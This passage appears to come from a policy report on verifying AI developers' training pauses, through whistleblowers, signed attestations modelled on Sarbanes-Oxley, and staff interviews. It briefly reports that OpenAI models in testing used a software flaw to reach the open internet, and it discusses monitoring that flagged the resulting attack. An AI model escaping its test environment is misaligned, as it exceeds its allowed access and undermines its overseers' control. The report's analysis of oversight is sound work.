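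OpenAI might have good grounds for the dismissals that it can't publish. thezvi, who mostly sides with the researchers, accepts that explaining a dismissal raises legal, ethical and practical problems. The company may also have learned to say less. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act it fired him for, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without knowing what information the three shared.

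The researchers' former colleagues have a similar problem. If OpenAI's account is correct, they can talk to outside safety groups as long as they follow the rules on sensitive information, but if the researchers' is correct, even a conversation that is part of their job can get them dismissed. A cautious employee who doesn't know which is true will probably avoid such conversations, including ones where a covert run might have come up.

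### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who shared safety information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the letter had 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November.

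OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. Congressman Greg Casar had already complained about its response to an earlier letter, calling the company's unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning" in a follow-up his office published. Members of the minority party can't force a company to answer their questions, but from January Democrats will control the House committees that can issue subpoenas.

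The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause until independent oversight was in place. They wrote as though the pause were still in force, but OpenAI had announced six days earlier that it had resumed frontier training on 1 October. They may have missed the announcement or been thinking of restrictions that remained.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carried its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded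 that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

OpenAI's own account partly supports the employees. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing had used a software flaw to reach the open internet. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the company later conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitoring system had flagged the attack more than 30 hours in advance in a replay of the events. The engineers knew by then what they were looking for, so the system might have done less well in July. Even so, the result suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

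An internal report of a broken pause would probably meet more resistance. The executives in this case only had to accept a delay, but the people who receive a report of a covert run might be the ones who approved it. Publicity also came too late to help, because the Times published its story in the autumn, after the attack. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the warnings. A six-week pause would leave even less time for publicity to make a difference.

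The two employees left a written record. Journalists could read what they had sent and how the executives had answered, so the story did not rest only on memories. An engineer who reported a covert training run internally would create similar evidence, even if managers ignored the report.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon, who forfeited Anthropic equity, announced his resignation on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times. Two days later, researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also voiced concerns about the pace of development. Beside its article *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), CBS News linked to a video about testimony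 by an "Anthropic whistleblower", probably Coxon, who had repeated a warning about AI.

He warned about where the industry was heading, and an investigator could not have confirmed or refuted that warning by examining a cluster or a set of logs. Calling him a "whistleblower" is misleading if it suggests that he revealed specific wrongdoing.

His motives therefore mattered more, because he had not reported a specific breach. He still held OpenAI equity when he attacked its main rival, which could suggest a financial motive, but that suspicion is weak because he attacked OpenAI as well. A suspicion that he wanted attention is much harder to disprove. If he had named a model and the date a forbidden run started, investigators could have tested the claim even if they thought he was acting out of spite.

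Warnings like Coxon's may still help bring about a pause. Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing frontier development within days of his resignation, though other events were also pushing them to do so. Coxon himself had been shaken by METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had helped produce that report.

### What the silence about broken pauses is worth

AI staff have kept talking to the press since the dismissals. In November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources, some of whom said that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were too dangerous to release. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises their claims, none of which seems to be that a company broke a pause. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay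 releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back for safety even if doing so harmed the company.

Many people talked about dangerous models and none is known to have mentioned a covert run, which is mildly reassuring. But only a few people would know about a covert run, and they would be much easier to identify than these sources or the staff who described Altman's September meeting.

The petition for a way to slow AI development gives a rough idea of how many employees might be inclined to report a secret pretraining run. Wang guessed that its 1,386 signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. If a developer randomly chose the 60 people who had to know about such a run, five or six of them would be signatories, but a sensible developer would not choose them at random.

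The pauses were also very short. If 100 people had known about a covert run during OpenAI's September pause, with the same 1 per cent leak rate as before, the chance of a leak would have been 3 per cent within 11 days and 17 per cent by the end of November, ten weeks after the pause began. If nothing had leaked by then, an outsider who started with a 20 per cent suspicion that OpenAI was cheating should have lowered it only to about 17 per cent.

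The dismissals could also change whom employees talk to. If staff conclude that calling journalists anonymously is safer than having known contacts with a safety group, more reports will go to people who can publish them but may not be able to judge the technical details. Someone at METR could probably tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, but a reporter might struggle to.

### How trade secrets get in the way

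OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak. Learning how a new model works could save a rival a great deal of time and money, and a developer can't control what an outsider does with the information, so it would be careless to ignore private conversations about its designs.

Someone who reports a broken pause may act much like someone who leaks a design. Both might use a personal phone to contact an outsider whom the company hasn't approved, and set the messages to disappear. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but to an investigator they can look like an attempt to destroy evidence. They may also hurt an innocent employee, who can't use the deleted messages to show that they contained no secrets.

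An investigation into a design leak could also expose a whistleblower by accident. An investigator who searches an engineer's phone for messages about Astra might find one about a covert training run. The developer could reduce this risk by asking an independent lawyer to search the phone and pass on only messages about the leaked design. Staff would still have to trust the lawyer, whom the developer would presumably be paying.

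In the Astra dispute, the secret and the safety concern were closely connected, because a model's design affects how easily people can follow its reasoning. But OpenAI could disclose the concern without revealing the design. According to Koch, the company's documentation acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor.

Someone reporting a broken pause would usually need to reveal even less. The name of the model, the cluster, the dates and a rough number of chips would be enough to start an inquiry, and a rival could not learn from them how to build the model. A developer could give staff written permission to share such facts with a named outside body, while still forbidding them to share designs. This would also partly meet a request in the researchers' letter for OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

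OpenAI's new assessors can't fully serve as that outside body. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four groups, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which would help an assessor who already knew whom to ask. But an engineer who wanted to report a covert training run in confidence would need another channel.

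## What would a signed statement of compliance add?

A signed statement would make particular people answerable for the claim that a pause is being kept. It would add most if staff who can see the training runs signed it and sent it to an outside body. A chief executive's signature alone would add little. American companies have more than twenty years of experience with such signatures, and the results are mixed.

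### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the phone company WorldCom. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told congressional investigators that he knew nothing of the company's financial problems. The act makes that excuse harder to use by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files reports with the SEC to personally certify those reports.

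Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7241* reproduces the wording). The officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls (SEC, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*), including the procedures meant to bring them important information. An officer who hasn't set up such procedures therefore can't sign honestly.

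Section 906 adds a shorter statement that the report fully complies with securities law, and the criminal penalties apply to this statement. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350* lists two levels of penalty. An officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not comply faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. An officer who also does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. Courts usually take "willfully" to mean that a person knew the conduct was unlawful.

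Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not make it a crime to sign a false certification carelessly. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a law review comment, argues that signing one recklessly should be a crime. The SEC can bring a civil case against a negligent officer, but under a similar law for training pauses, a chief executive who never asked what the clusters were being used for could sign a false statement without risking prison.

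A chief executive can't check every invoice, so many companies use sub-certification, in which managers sign for their own divisions and may ask the people below them to do the same. The act doesn't require this. It is useful because the people signing know the facts, but it also lets the chief executive blame them if the report turns out to be false. At an AI developer, the people who run each cluster might sign for the head of computing, who would sign for the chief executive.

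### What happened when executives first swore to their accounts

In June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate. Most had to do so by 14 August. Because so many faced the same deadline, researchers could test whether investors cared about the sworn statements.

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem followed 688 of these companies. They found no unusual reaction in share prices when executives certified, and none just after the deadline for companies whose executives had not. Haslem's explanation was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (quoted in Yeager, *FSU researcher*, 2007). It fits this explanation that the companies that missed the deadline included WorldCom, Adelphia and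 Dynegy (CNN/Money, *SEC certification*, 2002), which were all in public trouble already.

In *Taking the Oath*, Griffin and David Lont (2003) reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how far each share price moved in either direction and found larger movements around the SEC's order, the passage of the act and the first certifications. They also pointed out that the earlier study had included the days it was testing in its measure of a normal day's movement, and that some companies had announced their earnings on those days. Both criticisms are reasonable, but larger movements show only that investors noticed the rule. Griffin thought investors were uncertain about what it would cost.

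*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that share prices rose, on average, at companies whose executives certified. This is better evidence that the signatures reassured investors. Bank shares also rose slightly on the day of certification, mainly at banks that signed before the deadline. Together, these studies suggest that a signature reassures investors at most slightly.

For a pause, it matters more whether having to sign makes people check. CNN/Money's report gives two encouraging examples. As its executives signed, AOL Time Warner disclosed three transactions, worth about $49 million, that it might have wrongly counted as revenue. The advertising group Interpublic said it would correct more than five years of accounts after finding $68.5 million in improperly recorded charges. The companies might have found these errors anyway, but having to swear to the accounts personally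 by a deadline is a good reason to look. A head of computing who had to sign might likewise discover a training run that nobody had mentioned.

Optional signing can also reveal something about the signer. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies which volunteered a certification were less likely to have manipulated their earnings upwards. Honest companies may have been more willing to volunteer, so this doesn't show that signing made anyone honest. Evidence from India suggests a little more strongly that certification itself reduces manipulation. After the Companies Act of 2013 made certification of annual accounts mandatory, signs that companies were rounding up their profits faded in those accounts but remained in the quarterly accounts, which did not need certification. However, the act also changed much else about how companies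 report.

A well-known 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Some of its data came from the mileage that car owners reported to an insurer. The researchers later failed to replicate the effect, and in 2021 the bloggers behind Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the paper. The study compared two places to sign, so its failure doesn't show that signatures are useless, but a pause shouldn't rely on an honesty pledge at the top of a form.

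### A finance chief who tried to refuse

Weston Smith, the finance chief of the American rehabilitation clinic chain HealthSouth, knew that the company had been inflating its profits since 1996. On 5 August 2002, days after Sarbanes-Oxley became law, he told a senior colleague, Bill Owens, that he was quitting because he couldn't sign the certification it required. According to the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed*, Owens later testified that he laid out a plan while Smith drove him around for a couple of hours. They would end the fraud, blame the fall in profits on new Medicare rules and move Smith to a new surgical company with "clean" accounts.

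Smith met the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, the next day and agreed to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated* reports Smith's testimony that he had wanted to leave because he feared the new law, but that Scrushy had changed his mind. The accounts he certified on 14 August overstated HealthSouth's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003).

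The fraud came out seven months later, after Smith went to the authorities. He pleaded guilty in what prosecutors believed was the first case of false certification under the act, and Accounting Today reports that he was sentenced to 27 months in prison. The certification requirement clearly frightened him, and it may have helped end the fraud. But if a covert training run lasted six weeks, a confession seven months after a false signature would come far too late.

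Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the act. Prosecutors said he had directed the fraud, while his lawyers said that Owens, Smith and others had hidden it from him. In June 2005, a jury acquitted him of all 36 counts, even though 15 former executives had pleaded guilty, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported. The former executives who testified had made deals with prosecutors, which gave them a reason to blame him. According to EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal*, prosecutors had no independent evidence tying him to the fraud.

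Some experts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that jurors who weren't convinced Scrushy had tried to cheat shareholders were unlikely to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. His acquittal did not settle what he knew, and in 2009 an Alabama judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

The head of an AI developer could use Scrushy's defence and say that research leaders had hidden the covert run. Sub-certifications would weaken this defence only if some of them recorded bad news that had reached the chief executive. If all the subordinates had signed falsely, the sub-certifications would support it.

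Regulators have also made little use of the rule. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions over officers' certifications from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024. Most of the certification cases involved smaller companies, and nearly all added the charge to a larger claim of fraud. The SEC has apparently only ever brought one case that rested solely on a knowingly false certification, and none that rested solely on negligence. Prosecutors have since charged at least one person with filing a report containing a certification that the named officer allegedly never signed.

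An executive at a large company who signs carelessly therefore has little to fear in practice. The threat may still deter some deliberate lies, which the figures wouldn't show.

### A model attestation

For a pause, the statement should be narrow enough that an investigator could prove it false. After a six-week halt to pretraining, the person who schedules a developer's large training runs might sign something like this:

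> 1. I manage the Company's computing schedule. I can see every job on its three training clusters, but not jobs on machines it rents elsewhere.
> 2. From 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 to 24:00 UTC on 11 April 2027, nobody pretrained a model on those clusters, except as paragraph 4 allows.
> 3. "Pretraining" means changing a model's weights by training it to predict text or other data, whatever the project's name or purpose. It includes further pretraining of an existing model.
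> 4. The exception is for experiments that use fewer than 10^24 operations. Runs that contribute to the same model count as one experiment. Annex A lists every run above 10^23 operations.
> 5. I know of no other pretraining in that period by the Company, its subsidiaries or anyone working for them. I have no reason to suspect any, and I have not avoided finding out.
> 6. From 12 to 14 April I compared the schedule with power and chip-use records for each cluster. I asked the people named in Annex B what they had run, and I attach their answers.
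> 7. If I learn that any of this is wrong, I will tell the outside body receiving this statement within two days.

The limit in paragraph 4 is one per cent of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Without the rule on combining runs, a developer could split a frontier run into a hundred pieces and call each one an experiment. The exact limit matters less than having a number, because "small experiments" could mean almost anything at a company that trains frontier models.

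Paragraph 5 covers what the signer can't check directly. It is the weakest part of the statement, but it would make signing uncomfortable for someone who had heard a rumour. It also addresses signers who deliberately avoided asking.

Companies and their lawyers usually prefer loose wording, which can protect a liar or let an honest person sign a false statement without noticing.

| Phrase | How a dishonest signer could use it | How an ignorant signer could be wrong | Safer wording |
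|---|---|---|---|
| "To the best of my knowledge" | Deny later that anyone told them | Sign after seeing almost nothing | Say what the signer can see and has checked |
| "The company has not trained" | Have a subsidiary or cloud partner do it | Not know about rented chips | Name the clusters and include partners |
| "Our next frontier model" | Give the model another name | Not know which model is next | Define the type and amount of training |
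| "During the pause" | Claim that the pause had already ended | Have the wrong dates in mind | Give exact dates and times |
| "Except permitted research" | Call the run safety research | Believe the label | Set a size limit and list the exceptions |
| "After reasonable inquiry" | Ask only people who know nothing | Accept a manager's assurance | Name the people asked and the records checked |

Better wording makes an outright lie easier to prove, though it can't prevent one. An investigator would need only the cluster's records to test paragraph 2, not evidence of what the signer was thinking. Better wording also helps an honest employee see when they are being asked to sign a false statement.

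### One officer or the whole team?

An officer can stop a forbidden run, but if only the officer signs, only one person has to lie, and that person may have ordered the run. The alternative is to ask for signatures from everyone who schedules the chips, maintains the clusters or writes the training code.

In the earlier middle estimate for a covert pretraining run, these three groups came to 135 people, of whom 28 would have to know the run's purpose. If each of those 28 had a 5 per cent chance of refusing to sign a false statement, and they decided independently, there would be a 76 per cent chance of at least one refusal. If only the chief executive had to sign, and was as likely to refuse as each of the 28, the chance of a refusal would be 5 per cent.

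However, some staff at honest developers would also refuse, because they dislike signing legal documents, aren't sure that the statement is true, or want to talk to a lawyer first. If one per cent of staff refuse for such reasons, an honest developer that asks 135 people to sign has a 74 per cent chance of at least one refusal. For a cheating developer, the chance is 92 per cent when these ordinary refusals are included.

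An outsider who began with a 20 per cent suspicion of cheating should therefore lower it to about 7 per cent if everyone signed, but raise it only to 24 per cent if someone refused. A full set of signatures would be much more reassuring than six weeks of silence, which lowered the same suspicion only to 18 per cent on the earlier assumptions. A single unexplained refusal would be a reason to ask that person why. It would be much more concerning if 20 people refused, or if all the refusals came from one team. The refusal rates are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured them at an AI developer.

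The developer could also cheat by choosing who counts as a member of the team. If it moved the people behind a covert training run into a separate project, the remaining 107 might all sign in good faith. The list of signers should therefore include anyone with permission to start a large job on any cluster, and the outside body should compare that list with the access records. Contractors should sign too, since they may do much of the maintenance.

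Collecting 135 statements is not expensive, but people may stop reading a form they sign every week. The technicians' form could be much shorter than the scheduler's, asking only which clusters they worked on, whether the machines were busy, and whether anyone had asked them to hide or change a record.

### When somebody won't sign

By refusing to sign, an employee can convey information they aren't free to state. Internet companies have done something similar with the warrant canary, a routine statement that the company has not received a certain kind of secret government order. If an order arrives with a ban on mentioning it, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one.

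The social media company Reddit said in a report published in 2015 that it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for information about its users. The next year's report left that statement out. When asked about it, the chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either way. Readers could reasonably suspect that an order had arrived, but they couldn't tell what kind it was, or rule out that Reddit's lawyers had become more cautious.

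A similar routine would suit an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement, who could give a warning by leaving the weekly form unsigned, without naming a model or contacting a journalist. A single statement at the end of a six-week pause would give the warning too late, so staff would need to sign throughout. They would also need to sign when they left the company or changed jobs, because someone could otherwise resign instead of openly refusing to sign.

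The law is less clear about whether executives may refuse to sign. Faegre Baker Daniels (2002), a law firm, advised clients that Sarbanes-Oxley neither expressly allowed an officer to withhold a certification nor set a criminal penalty for doing so. But Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, cited a Justice Department letter saying that prosecutors could use existing criminal laws against executives who failed to file. Punishing refusal may be sensible for company accounts, which investors need, but it would be a mistake for a pause, because a witness who faces punishment for refusing and only a small risk for lying will probably lie.

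Smith's case at HealthSouth shows how managers can suppress a refusal to sign before anyone outside learns of it. He had a good reason to refuse and was ready to give up his job, but within about a day his colleagues had persuaded him to sign, and investors saw an ordinary certification. The plan to move him to the surgical business would also have let someone else sign later certifications. Owens, who was finance chief by the time the fraud came out, also pleaded guilty to filing a false certification, according to the Department of Justice's *HealthSouth Officer Charged with Conspiracy to Commit Wire and Securities Fraud* (2003).

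An AI developer could apply pressure more politely. A manager might remind the last few employees who haven't signed that the company's stock-market listing depends on everyone signing, or a lawyer might tell them that everyone else is satisfied with the wording. Suppose there is an even chance that such pressure makes everyone sign, at honest and cheating developers alike. A full set of signatures would then lower the estimated chance of cheating from 20 per cent to only 18 per cent, instead of to 7 per cent. Outsiders who didn't know about the pressure would be far more reassured than they should be.

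The best protection is for the outside body to send the form directly to each employee and receive the answer itself. This would also make a forged signature harder to pass off. The developer would learn how many people had signed but not which ones. The form could let people who don't sign choose between "the statement is false", "I don't know enough to sign" and "I would rather not say". That would separate most of the ordinary refusals from the serious ones. Pay and promotion should not depend on the answer.

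Even so, a manager who knew that only three people understood a covert run could probably guess who had refused to sign. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in illegal activity, which might protect an employee if the false statement would itself be illegal. If the pause was voluntary and announced in a blog post, whether the statement would be illegal would again depend on what else the company had said.

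### Who has to sign today?

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord is voluntary, though it might seem the natural place to require signed statements of compliance. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

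The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and try to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

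None of the four commitments requires an officer to certify anything, and none concerns a pause. The six executives personally signed a promise about what their companies would do, so an executive whose company later falls short has not necessarily made a false statement. An attestation describes what has already happened, so it is either true or false when the person signs it.

The accord's outside auditor could still collect the statements, and the board committee could ask why some were missing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company could choose an auditor who never asks its staff to sign anything. The signers accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense later, and a duty to certify a declared pause would be a small addition to such a law.

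SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to the developer, not to a named officer, so Sarbanes-Oxley may be the more useful law for now. Its Section 302 covers a company's whole quarterly or annual report, not only the accounts. If Alphabet or Meta wrote in such a report that it had halted pretraining, its chief executive and chief financial officer would have to certify that, to their knowledge, the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact. Anthropic's and OpenAI's officers would have to do the same once their companies were publicly listed.

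This would be better than a blog post, but it has limits. The company decides whether to mention the pause, and could describe it as vaguely as the "recently" in Anthropic's prospectus. A lawyer might argue that a few weeks' training was not material to investors. A six-week pause could also begin and end between two quarterly reports, so the first certificate might arrive after the forbidden run had finished. Only the two top officers would have to sign, not the people who schedule the chips.

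## How do inspection schemes, proposed and existing, use staff testimony?

Researchers have published at least four detailed proposals in which inspectors would interview an AI developer's staff or receive reports from them. No government has adopted any of these proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside assessors who can talk to some employees, but none of these assessors appears to have the job of checking whether a pause is being kept.

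An interview can avoid the main weakness of a signed form, which is that the signer only has to address the words on the page. If a scheduler says evaluators were using a cluster in mid-December, an interviewer can ask which evaluators and then question them.

### What the proposals expect from staff

All four proposals concern agreements between governments, especially the United States and China. The hardest case they consider is a state hiding a project from other states, rather than a company breaking a promise. The proposals are not fully independent of one another, because three have the same lead author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence.

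The fourth, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, comes mostly from RAND, the institute for which Lewis Bohn wrote his memorandum on citizen reporting in the 1950s. It describes six ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A determined state could probably get round the hardware until engineers solve several difficult problems, but governments could start talking to staff with fairly little preparation.

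How well that would work is unclear. A whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether they can lie without getting caught. An interviewer would mostly look for inconsistencies between people's answers. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them. Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening people, but thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look.

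The RAND proposal covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. This includes a large pretraining run but excludes a small RL run and perhaps any run short enough to fit within a six-week pause.

Scher and Thiergart are more confident about staff testimony. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes "likely to be effective" for checking many kinds of claim, including those about models, working practices and chip production. Most of the other methods they examine would need years of research before they could be used.

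*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as in the model attestation, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. Interviews and whistleblowers would play a larger part in enforcing the treaty's limits on research, because a researcher can improve an algorithm with very few chips. In a voluntary pause, no inspector monitors the developer's chips, so staff would have to be witnesses to the training itself.

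Of the four, Scher is the most specific about whom inspectors should question. Inspectors would interview researchers whose skills or ordinary work make a violation relatively likely, along with officials who might know of a secret project. They would ask whether the researchers had done forbidden work since the rules took effect. Scher doesn't specify how often or where the interviews should happen. Under two related methods, inspectors would place full-time auditors inside the most important organisations, and those organisations would periodically submit attestations from at least five employees in different divisions.

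Scher ranks these methods informally by cost and benefit. For finding secret projects, whistleblowers rank first of eight methods and interviews fourth, behind two kinds of intelligence gathering. For watching known developers, automatic review of their code ranks first of 12, resident auditors second and signed attestations sixth. Attestations would be cheap, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent cheat.

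| Proposal | What staff would be asked about | How practical it is | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whether declared uses of chips are accurate and whether any uses are hidden | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices who are loyal or lie well |
| Scher and Thiergart | Models, working practices and chip production | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents | Covert data centres |
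| Scher and colleagues | Forbidden research, and the location of hidden chips | Technically possible, but without political support today | Covert projects backed by a state |
| Scher | Forbidden research since the rules took effect | Straightforward to start | Secret data centres, especially once AI can do the research |

Secret data centres are a smaller problem for a company's pause than for a treaty, since a company can't hide a building from its own government as easily as a state can hide one from a rival. A company's closest equivalent to a secret data centre is a cluster rented from a cloud company. The developer's usual technicians would know nothing about it, so an inspector would need to question the cloud company's staff too.

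### Why interviewing everyone protects the person who talks

Calling a hotline sets an employee apart from their colleagues. A phone record or a message to a known inspector could be enough to identify the employee, even if the employer never learns what they said. OpenAI's leak investigators reportedly started from a suspected outside contact and asked to see three researchers' chats with him.

If the inspector interviews everyone, an engineer can reveal a covert run without the meeting itself raising suspicion. This only works if the interviews look alike from outside. If most people come out after 20 minutes and one comes out after two hours, colleagues will suspect that person of reporting something. The inspector should therefore keep every interview to the same length and collect further details in the next round.

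Like signed statements, regular interviews also get an answer from people who would never pick up the phone.

The earlier middle estimates were that 60 people would know the purpose of a covert pretraining run and 12 would know the purpose of a small RL run. The table compares interviewing all staff with interviewing a random tenth of them. It assumes that each person who knows the purpose has a 5 per cent chance of giving the run away in an interview, independently of the others.

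| Covert run | Chance of exposure if inspectors interview everyone | If they interview one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 60 people know | 95% | 26% |
| Small RL run, 12 people know | 46% | 6% |

The 5 per cent is a guess, and people at one company do not act independently. If there were an even chance that managers had persuaded everyone to tell the same false story, the 95 per cent would fall to 48. But the comparison shows why a few interviews with selected staff are a poor substitute for a full round.

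Two interviewers could question 240 people, the middle estimate for everyone who would notice a pretraining run, in about a week, at 20 minutes each (80 hours in total). They could hold one round early in a six-week pause, another in the middle and a third just after it ended. The inspector wouldn't know in advance whom to ask, so the list would have to come from access records, as it would for signed statements. At a big developer, the list might be several times longer.

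Interviews protect a witness less when few people could have supplied the information. If only three people know the name of a cluster and an inspector asks to see that cluster the next morning, their manager will know that one of the three probably talked. Waiting until the end of the round and then asking for records of every cluster would protect the witness better, but a week's delay matters during a short pause.

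### Why the questions should be narrow

A developer has good reason to fear an outsider who asks hundreds of its engineers what they are working on. Their answers would reveal model designs, training methods and plans for new products. An inspector checking a pause needs much less than that, and could agree a list of questions with the developer beforehand:

1. Between these dates, did you start, run or repair a training job above the agreed size?
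2. Did you see such a job that was missing from the register of runs?
3. Did anyone ask you to change, delete or mislabel a record?
4. Did a close colleague move to work that nobody would explain to you?
5. Is there anything else about the pause that we should know?

Most employees could answer the first four questions with a yes or no. If someone said yes, the inspector could ask for the few details needed to start an inquiry, such as the cluster and the dates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends similar limits for whistleblower programmes, which it describes as "narrowly scoped" and "non-public".

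An agreed list of questions also protects the employee. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed disagree with the company about which conversations with outsiders it had allowed. A developer that had approved the questions in writing would find it hard to argue that answering them breached confidentiality.

But a developer that helps write the questions can leave out the important one. If it is secretly doing RL, it may readily agree to questions about pretraining. It could also rehearse the answers with its staff. To make rehearsal harder, the two sides could agree on 50 questions and let the inspector choose a different few for each round. The fifth question on the list above also helps because it lets an employee mention something that nobody thought to ask about. Including it poses a small risk to the developer's secrets, but without it a skilled cheat could probably plan around the list.

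### Interview rights in arms control

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, as Scher points out, already explicitly allows inspectors to interview people who work at a facility. Inspectors may ask only what the inspection requires, and representatives of the inspected country attend the interviews. The representatives can object to a question as irrelevant, and the inspectors can then put it in writing. If the country refuses to allow an interview or an answer, the inspectors can record the refusal in their report.

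These rules protect secrets fairly well but do little for a frightened witness, since a chemist is unlikely to accuse the government in front of its officials. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. That would be a reasonable safeguard against hostile interrogation, but the equivalent in an AI company would be a company lawyer sitting beside the engineer. A lawyer the employee chose would be much better.

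Ordinary nuclear safeguards depend mainly on measuring nuclear material and checking records. The strongest right to interview people was a special case, created for Iraq. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 let nuclear and other weapons inspectors question anyone they wished there, in private and at a place of their choosing, and take interviewees and their families abroad. In March 2003, chief weapons inspector Hans Blix told the Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted on its terms, so the right to a private interview evidently didn't make most of them feel safe enough to accept.

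The nuclear power industry offers a precedent for stationing inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978, according to Scher. A resident inspector gets to know the staff and can notice when someone changes jobs or stops coming to meetings, which a visitor would miss. But the inspector may also grow too friendly with the staff.

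An agreement also needs a rule for developers that won't let their staff talk at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself and presuming that it hides something worse, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule could not apply to the pauses of 2026, because neither developer had agreed to interviews about them.

### What assessors can ask at Anthropic

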